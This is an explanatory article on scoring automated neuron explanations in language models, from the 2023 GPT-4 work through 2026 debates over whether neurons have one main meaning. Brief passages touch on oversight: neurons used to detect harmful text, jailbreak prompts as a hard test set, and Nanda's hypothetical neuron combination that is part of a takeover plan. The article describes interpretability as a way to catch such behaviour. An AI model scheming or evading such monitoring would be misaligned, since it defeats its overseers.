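*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 was then given only the explanation and some other text, and predicted the activation at each token on the same scale. The prediction is the average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives each one. If GPT-4 gives a probability of 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 3, the prediction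 is 6.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the predicted ones $s_i$, where a bar marks an average over all the tokens:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. Here are an invented neuron's activations on a six-token sentence, with the predictions from two explanations, "money" and "prices".

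| | She | paid | ten | dollars | in | cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "money" | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted from "prices" | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three rows averages 3. For "money", the products of the deviations add up to 52 and the squared deviations to 68 and 46, so the score is 52 divided by the square root of 68 × 46, or 0.93. "Prices" scores only 0.38, because it leads the simulator to predict a strong response to "ten" and none to "cash". Halving every prediction would leave both scores unchanged, since correlation doesn't depend on scale. Strongly activating tokens count the most, with "dollars" alone contributing 30 of the 52.

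Correlation measures whether an explanation predicts a neuron's activations, but errors on some tokens matter more to the model's output than errors on others. Bills and colleagues therefore defined a stricter score based on ablation. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones, let GPT-2 XL continue from there, and measured how far its probabilities for the next token moved. They compared this with the movement when the neuron stayed at its average activation:

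$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in output with predicted activations}}{\text{change in output with the average activation}}.$$

If substituting the average activation changes the output by 0.010 and substituting the predicted activations changes it by 0.002, the score is 0.8. An explanation that does no better than the average scores 0. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute and they found correlation a reasonable substitute.

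Even a perfect ablation score would not show what the neuron does. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter or help count sentences. The explanation "periods" would predict its activations equally well in both cases.

Bills and colleagues also considered whether an explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that makes no sense to a person. To check, they asked people to compare explanations, and people preferred the higher-scoring ones.

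### What the scores showed in 2023

Most explanations scored poorly, with an average of 0.151, according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, while *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* counts about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. A score of 0.718 was higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of neurons. The thousand best-explained neurons scored between 0.83 and 0.98, and most are in the first few layers, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023).

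OpenAI remarked that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting. A neuron that always fires on the same word, for example, is easy to explain. The researchers found more interesting ones by looking for neurons whose explanations predicted their activations better than a table of each token's average activation. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, list some that depend on context. One fires on "had" only in hypothetical statements, another on "together" only after "get", and another when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5.

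Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain, which could also account for the effect of size. Scores rose slowly with the size of the explainer model, and GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Training subject models with a different activation function raised scores too.

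A neuron may score low because it responds to many concepts, or to one that is hard to describe in a short phrase. The explainer may also have missed an obvious concept, or the simulator may have applied a good explanation badly. In addition, the explainer worked only from the strongest activations, which biased its explanations. The 2023 average therefore doesn't estimate how many neurons are interpretable. A 2026 re-reading of the same model has since claimed that most of its neurons have one main meaning.

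Bills and colleagues also tried explaining directions instead of neurons. They started from a random direction in a layer's activations, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched those predicted from the explanation, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. So the layer contains directions that GPT-4 can explain well. But the procedure searches for directions that fit an explanation, and it doesn't require the model to use them. The result calls for caution because even random directions in BERT showed convincing patterns.

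### Are the best explanations correct?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether a score of 0.8 means the explanation is right. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, and built two sets of sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the explanation. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

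On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their explanations, and only 50% of the strings that they fired on fit the explanation. (This study, too, swaps the terms precision and recall.) The F1 score was 0.56. Explanations assigned to neurons at random scored zero, so GPT-4's explanations carried information about their neurons. But among these 300 neurons, explanations with higher original scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

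Some neurons failed to fire on words their labels covered, and some fired on unrelated text. In the test sentences, a neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for color words did not fire on "magenta". The test is harsh in that it counts any activation above zero as firing, so a weak response to an unrelated word lowers the result as much as a strong one.

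Part of the problem is vague wording. More than 30% of the explanations for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". In the study's example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Such explanations are hard to refute because each reading predicts different activations.

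The researchers then tested whether the explanations identify neurons that the model uses. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, replacing the activations of a growing share of a layer's neurons. They chose the neurons at random, by the score of GPT-4's explanation for the concept, or by how well the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words in the test sentences.

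On every task except numbers, the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as random ones. The neurons chosen by their activations had a much larger effect, and in the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect of the whole layer. The comparison favors choosing neurons by activation, because that method used the test words themselves. Still, it shows that relevant neurons existed and that the written explanations mostly failed to identify them.

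### How a high score can hide errors

An explanation can score 0.8 and still be wrong half the time because of how Bills and colleagues chose texts for scoring. Neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample might contain no activations. The researchers therefore scored each explanation on ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five drawn at random.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. The five strongly activating excerpts all contain "2000", so the simulator predicts them correctly. The error affects the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%, and the explanation can get a perfect score the rest of the time.

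Oikarinen and colleagues showed that the problem is general. Ordinary correlation passed their checks with missing and false labels, but it failed them when computed on a sample that was half top inputs and half random ones. They also tested the measures on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. They used each measure to score every pairing of a neuron with a possible concept, then checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. A perfect measure gets 1 on this test, and guessing gets about 0.

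| Measure | Neurons whose score dropped when labels were missing | Neurons whose score dropped when false labels were added | Finding the known concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random inputs | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, half top inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation, random inputs | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |
| Rank correlation, half top inputs | 80% | 60% | 0.34 |
| Share of the neuron's top inputs that fit the name | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
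| Share of inputs fitting the name that activate the neuron | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |

People compute the fifth measure when they look at a neuron's top texts and ask whether the name fits, which is perhaps the most common check. It cannot detect a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for the pet neuron. A sample that is half top inputs has much of the same weakness. In these experiments the sample contained 25 random inputs, and if one input in a thousand has a false label, the chance that any of the 25 has one is about 2.5%.

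The last measure has the opposite weakness, since it accepts names that are too narrow. The name "dog" passes for the pet neuron as long as every dog activates it. Methods that generate new texts from an explanation and check whether those texts activate the neuron share this weakness, because they don't test what else activates it.

Rank correlation uses only the order of the activations. Most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron, so the result depends mainly on their order, which is mostly noise. Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 reports on sparse autoencoders used rank correlation on samples weighted toward high activations. An explanation score from any of these studies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which texts the researchers used.

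### Transluce's descriptions of Llama 3.1

Choi and colleagues at the interpretability organization Transluce applied the method to all 458,752 MLP neurons in a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons are gated, so the team separately described the texts that produced each neuron's most positive and most negative activations. The two sets of texts can be related. For example, one neuron's most negative activations are on texts about the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive ones are on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra".

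The main change was to write many descriptions and keep the best. The explainer, a version of GPT-4o mini, wrote 25 candidates for each pole, and a simulator scored them. For a neuron in the last layer, the scores of five sampled candidates ranged from 0.01 for "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" to 0.86 for word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The gain from adding candidates shrinks quickly. The team therefore trained the explainer on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. The original explainer would need about 150 candidates to match 50 from the trained one.

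They also replaced the large simulator with Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict activations directly from a description. They got better descriptions by marking the strongly activating tokens in the text instead of listing an activation value beside every token.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and those of a human expert 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, wrote about three descriptions per neuron and could revise each after seeing its score. The scores depend on the simulator. When the team scored the same descriptions with Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model that had not been trained for simulation, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34.

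Because the models, texts, explainers and simulators all differ, the rise from 0.15 for GPT-2 XL to 0.61 for Llama does not mean that Llama's neurons are four times as easy to explain. Choi and colleagues also scored each description on 20 top excerpts and only five random ones, an even more lopsided mix than in 2023. They acknowledge that a trained simulator may learn connections between descriptions and activations that a person would not recognize, and that their scores provide little information about weaker activations. Their tool also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

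Scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose, so they do not always decline with depth as they did in GPT-2 XL.

The cost of explaining each neuron or SAE feature has fallen a great deal. OpenAI described its procedure as "quite compute intensive". The table compares Transluce's costs with estimates from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* and from the research group EleutherAI, whose estimate is for explaining 1.5 million SAE features in GPT-2.

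| Source | What the cost covers | Total | Each |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Importance of Prompt Tuning* | 1,000 neurons, five prompts, GPT-4 explaining and GPT-3.5 simulating | $280 | $0.28 |
| Choi and colleagues | 458,752 neurons, both poles, 25 candidates per pole | $21,125 | $0.046 |
| EleutherAI, earlier methods | 1.5 million SAE features | about $200,000 | $0.13 |
| EleutherAI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5 million SAE features | $8,500 | $0.006 |
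| EleutherAI, with Llama 3.1 | 1.5 million SAE features | $1,300 | $0.0009 |

Cheap explanations allowed large-scale comparisons of neurons with SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the features were much more interpretable than neurons, even when it kept only the most active neurons in each layer. Choi and colleagues still chose neurons because neurons proved useful for finding the causes of a model's errors and did not require training SAEs first.

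The 2023 method is still used, with newer models writing the explanations. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse and explain the parts of language models, lists two explanations of the same unit in GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 Turbo's explanation is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's mentions one basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. Neither has a score, so readers can't tell from the site which is better.

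### Splitting a neuron's explanation into several meanings

All of these methods look for one explanation per neuron or pole, but any single explanation of a neuron with several meanings will score badly. *NeuronScope* (January 2026) was designed for such neurons and gives each neuron several explanations. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of the texts that activate the neuron most, then splits them into single-condition sentences, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering program groups similar sentences and keeps one from each group. In each of up to five rounds, GPT-4o then writes eight new versions of each remaining sentence, guided by the scores of earlier versions.

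Liu and colleagues tested it on four layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Score before rewriting, by layer | Score after rewriting, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Rewriting the explanations raised the score in every layer, by 0.05 to 0.10. Some of this gain may be due to chance, because the system picks the best of up to 40 new versions of each explanation and Liu and colleagues don't describe a separate set of texts for the final score. Choi and colleagues checked for this in their own work and found that scores fell by only about 0.04 on new texts.

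The table does not show that several explanations are better than one, because both columns use the same split into meanings. Liu and colleagues show their explanations side by side with single descriptions from Transluce's method, but do not score the two against each other. They studied the 200 neurons in each layer that fire most often, which may have more meanings than a typical neuron. They note that the repeated rewriting adds computation but do not say how much.

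Their printed examples suggest that the system sometimes splits one meaning into several. For a Llama neuron in layer 5, its six final explanations are all about code. Three concern the symbol "#" or the start of a comment, and two concern faulty or unfinished code. GPT-4o's first draft also mentioned words like "Calculate" and "Compute", which is a plausible second meaning, but none of the final explanations includes it.

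Another neuron in the same layer responds to names such as Corvallis, Auburn, Pullman and Rolla. Transluce's method explains it as the names of particular U.S. cities, often near a mention of a university. *NeuronScope* gives three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. Each is a more general version of the one before, so if the third is true, the other two are unnecessary. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a village with no university would help to decide between them.

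## The 2026 claim that most neurons have one main meaning

*NeuronScope* sometimes splits one meaning into several. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that interpretability researchers in general had made a similar mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and started the 2023 OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons. He now thinks most neurons in language models have one main meaning, and that researchers, himself included, misread the best-known evidence against this. If he is right, researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate their meanings.

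Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. Most of its evidence about why neurons appear to have mixed meanings comes from an image classifier, but its percentages come from language models.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, became the standard example of polysemanticity after Chris Olah, Cammarata and others described it in *Zoom In* (2020). It responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, which seem to have nothing in common. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of going back to the grid of images that activate the neuron most. Cammarata had seen the grid hundreds of times but had never spent a few seconds asking what the images might all share. When he did, he almost immediately came up with an answer, a V shape.

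The label "V shape" predicts the neuron's response to other images fairly well. Pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces, and reports that rounded shapes push the neuron's activation in the opposite direction. A Dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The label "cats and cars" would not have predicted the response to the pool table or the flames.

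But the neuron may not be a pure V detector. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. Edited images could test how much of the response the V explains. If the neuron responds only to the shape, a plain drawing of a V should activate it about as strongly as a cat's face, and a cat with its ears flattened should barely activate it. If the neuron also detects cats and cars themselves, the drawing should activate it less than a cat's face does.

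Cammarata reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. When a neuron puzzles him, he asks how he would describe it if he couldn't use groups of nouns.

### How one neuron could collect several meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one concept during training and then adds others that branch off from those it already has. His example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, without knowing that "diy" had linked them.

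On Cammarata's account, concepts share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, so a neuron's mixture of concepts reveals something about how the network works. If superposition were the cause, the choice of which concepts share a neuron would be close to arbitrary, and the mixture would reveal little.

He tested the two accounts on InceptionV1. He could interpret almost no neurons in the original network's last layer. He then retrained the network with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He now rates 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, a change that added no neurons should not have removed it. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts more mixtures of unrelated concepts in the smaller versions,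 but he found coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

The other classic example was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

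In language models, the link between the texts a neuron fires on can be hard for a person to see. Thezvi quotes an example from a frontier model, where a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in them. Few annotators in earlier neuron studies would have thought to do that.

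The weakness of recursive generalization is that "related" has no clear limit. "Iy" and "do it yourself" are two steps apart, and with enough steps one can connect almost any two concepts. The ResNet-50 neuron that responds to skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones might have spread from snow to sled dogs, but that explanation is easy to invent and could easily be false. Evidence from training is much better because it can show whether the neuron learned the intermediate concept first. Cammarata has some of this evidence for image models. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they grew into what he calls reasonable, adjacent territory.

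### The case for superposition

The argument for superposition begins with small artificial networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of concept strengths $x$ into a shorter list of numbers $h$ and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

When each concept is rare, such a network learns to store more concepts than $h$ has numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with five concepts in two neurons. Suppose the concepts, A to E, have directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only A is present, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero leaves only A. But if A and C are both present, the readings for A and C are 0.19 each, and the reading for B, which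 lies between them, is 0.62. The same steps then leave only B, so the network detects B instead of A and C.

Superposition arose in these networks through ordinary training, but this can't establish that it arises in large language models. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the results generalize.

The most direct evidence from a language model came in 2023, when Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on a small one-layer transformer. A rater scored neurons and SAE features on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Cammarata replies that this model was small and the tools of the time were weak. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same tools worked so much better on the features. A full reply would require rating that model's neurons again with current methods.

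Some neurons in newer small models also seem to have mixed meanings. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into subunits, describes three neurons in layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third neuron's description scored 0.93 on an automatic test, the highest of the three, so a high score does not rule out mixed meanings. The three neurons are illustrations, not a random sample, and nobody has followed them through training to see whether their meanings are connected.

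Theory gives some support to both sides. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) assumes that the things a network must represent are sparse and distinct from each other and that activations can't be negative. It proves that the best code then gives each neuron a single meaning if there are enough neurons, and spreads concepts over many neurons if there are too few. The dispute over language models may therefore depend on whether they have enough neurons. If Cammarata is right that the neurons in his small image models became coarser instead of mixing unrelated concepts, his results conflict with this theory.

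Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, the residual stream would still have superposition. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another. If most of the 6,400 neurons represent different things, their output directions must overlap, which is superposition. Researchers may therefore still need SAEs or other tools to read the residual stream.

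### The audits and the 1.7%

Cammarata has published two sets of percentages for language models. The table compares them with the 2023 result that he uses as a baseline.

| Reading | Unit and sample | Criterion | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's explanation predicts the activations, by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 neurons drawn at random | One main meaning | About 70% |
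| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

Cammarata estimates that another 7% or so of the poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand a further 2% to 4%. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so that last group would be 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

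Thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The two GPT-2 XL figures, 1.7% and 70%, show this best because they concern the same model. Random sampling of 500 neurons adds an uncertainty of only about four percentage points, so the rise must come from better tools, a different criterion or both.

The 2023 criterion was much stricter. Judging by that year's scores, a share of 1.7% corresponds to a cutoff of about 0.7. A neuron with one main meaning can easily score lower. Suppose a neuron either fires or doesn't, that 80% of its firings are on currency, and that it fires on half of all currency tokens. An auditor would probably say that its main meaning is currency. But if currency tokens are rare, the correlation between the explanation and the activations is close to the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.63.

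The unit is also different, because each pole of a neuron is counted separately. In a gated model like Qwen3-32B, a neuron whose positive activations are about sport and whose negative activations are about chemistry would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles had one job, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole, and some of those neurons would have unrelated jobs at the two poles. The rise from 70% in GPT-2 XL to 90% in Qwen is therefore weak evidence for Cammarata's belief that larger models have narrower neurons. GPT-2 XL's neurons barely go below zero, so an audit of that model covers only one pole per neuron.

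Cammarata himself notes that the percentage changes with the layer, with how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it, and with what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages do. Weak activations tend to add related meanings. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tool's mistakes also made some neurons seem to have more unrelated meanings than they did. When it listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, the neuron was often responding where the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text.

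In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. This criterion is weaker than having one main job, since a neuron with three related jobs would also pass. He notes that the samples were small. He doubts that a single score is useful, but kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it.

The essay extends the claim to models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but its summary reports only "similar results" for them, with no separate percentages. Cammarata left the details to a companion paper, whose main results come from a model with 35 billion parameters. An audit at the larger scale may be affordable. At Transluce's price of about 4.6 cents per neuron, describing every neuron in Qwen3-32B would cost around $75,000, though checking the descriptions would be harder than producing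 them.

### The companion paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues, 10 November 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

In the paper, Tigges and colleagues studied what each neuron does rather than what its top texts have in common. They traced which earlier components made it fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped the firings into "modes", each with its own computational role. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Neurons with several modes had only a small number of them. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team also concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is more cautious than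 the title of Cammarata's essay.

They also tested how many of a neuron's activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2 (in natural-log units), that rise would lower the typical probability given to the correct token by about 6%. Tigges and colleagues describe this effect as modest. They conclude that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If so, the weak activations that cause most of the difficulty in naming neurons may matter less than they seem to. In ResNet-50, by contrast, the strongest tenth of images accounted for only 31% of a neuron's effect.

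*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) independently applied the same procedure to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number needed also rose with size in the other three families of models that are not mixtures of experts, by between 1.4-fold and 6.1-fold. Tracing one prediction would therefore mean reading far more neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest, even if each was easier to name.

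Inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% figure leaves out a shared expert that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues did not alter. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. If all active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the limit. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert. Inneratom-ai has not run that check on the Goodfire model, and notes that the model's router depends less on what the token is.

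The descriptions in the companion paper come from AI agents that run experiments on each neuron. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a weak test because random text seldom mentions any animal, for example, so "animal" would pass as a description of a neuron that fires only on pets. Also, if a neuron fires in one passage in a hundred and the 5% error rate applies equally to firing and non-firing passages, the neuron would have fired in only about 16% of the passages the model flagged.

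Two other tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In one, a model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, and Tigges and colleagues replaced the ablated values with the simulated ones. This undid 73% of the ablation damage that could be undone. In the other, a model wrote text from the description that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A model could pass the second test for a neuron with two meanings by writing about only one of them, so passing shows that the description is at least partly right, but it may be incomplete.

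testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what texts Goodfire used, and lists some that would be harder, including gibberish, jailbreak prompts and novel patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. The BERT neuron with a different apparent meaning in each collection is a good reason to want this. People who hope to use interpretability to catch unexpected behavior also need neuron descriptions that hold up on unusual text.

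### Judging neurons by what they write

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. Their work at Anthropic is some of the best independent support for Cammarata's claim.

One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires when the model is asked about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John" to the output, though someone reading only the texts would conclude that the neuron mixes hacking with the Bible. Transluce's automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

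In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This differs from Cammarata's 90% claim. A neuron always adds some multiple of one fixed vector, so its output should be more uniform than the texts that trigger it. The finding is useful for understanding how a neuron affects the model's answer, but less useful for detecting a text's subject, because the "John" neuron can fire on text about either hacking or scripture.

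Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested how well neurons detect harmful text. Neurons chosen by their top texts, descriptions and outputs generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering, the neurons were about as good as trained methods.

### Objections from other researchers

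Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata argues that two or three meanings in a neuron form a group because the network treats them as similar, and that the reason for the grouping matters more than how many there are. This addresses how networks learn, but Nanda's objection concerns the 90% figure, which depends on the definition.

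Nanda also doubts that naming neurons can give a guarantee about a model. He gives the example, reported by Hindustan Times, of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Qwen3-32B has over a trillion pairs of neurons, so a complete list of single-neuron meanings would leave nearly all possible combinations unexamined.

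There is some evidence that combinations carry meanings of their own. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which studied SAE features rather than MLP neurons, examined the tokens on which two features both fired. For some pairs, a language model found nothing in common between the two features, yet the shared tokens formed a clear concept. For 6 of 120 pairs, the shared tokens had no describable pattern. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for MLP neurons. In one case, six neurons and four others that are always on were enough to preserve a model's prediction when the researchers removed all other MLP computation in the same six layers. For many prompts, however, the method found no such small group.

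Cammarata accepts that the role of combinations is an open question. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, he said that some people had taken his claims too far and that the news was not a full solution. His essay partly replies to Nanda by arguing that each explained neuron constrains the explanations of the neurons connected to it, so understanding a whole network may be easier than finding only the parts that concern, say, deception. He calls the strongest version of this argument, that reading neurons may be most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative".

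Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. The first criticism was fair, because the essay's audits were preliminary, though Potts spoke before the companion paper came out. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because naming what makes a neuron fire is much easier than explaining how it and hundreds of thousands of others together produce an answer. Work on neuron circuits addresses part of that harder problem. For instance, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing computation as SAE features.

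### What a decisive audit would need

The main obstacle to settling the 90% claim is the criterion for what counts as one main meaning. Sampling error is easy to control, since an estimate of 90% from 500 randomly drawn poles would have a margin of error of under three points.

An audit should mix real neurons with random directions from the same layer and not tell raters which is which, because random directions in the BERT study gave patterns as convincing as those of individual coordinates. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their paper. A further control would test how loosely raters interpret "related". It would pool the top texts of two randomly chosen neurons and ask raters whether the combined set has one main job, perhaps with offshoots. If raters often found a link, many of the links they find within single neurons would be suspect too.

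An untrained network is the other important control. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but the texts that most activate one of its neurons may still share a word, because each word has its own fixed starting vector. Raters might well judge that such a neuron has one meaning. Researchers who trained SAEs on randomly initialized transformers found that common summary scores are often not enough to show that an SAE has captured anything the model learned. For neurons, the informative number would be how far the trained model's score exceeds the untrained model's.

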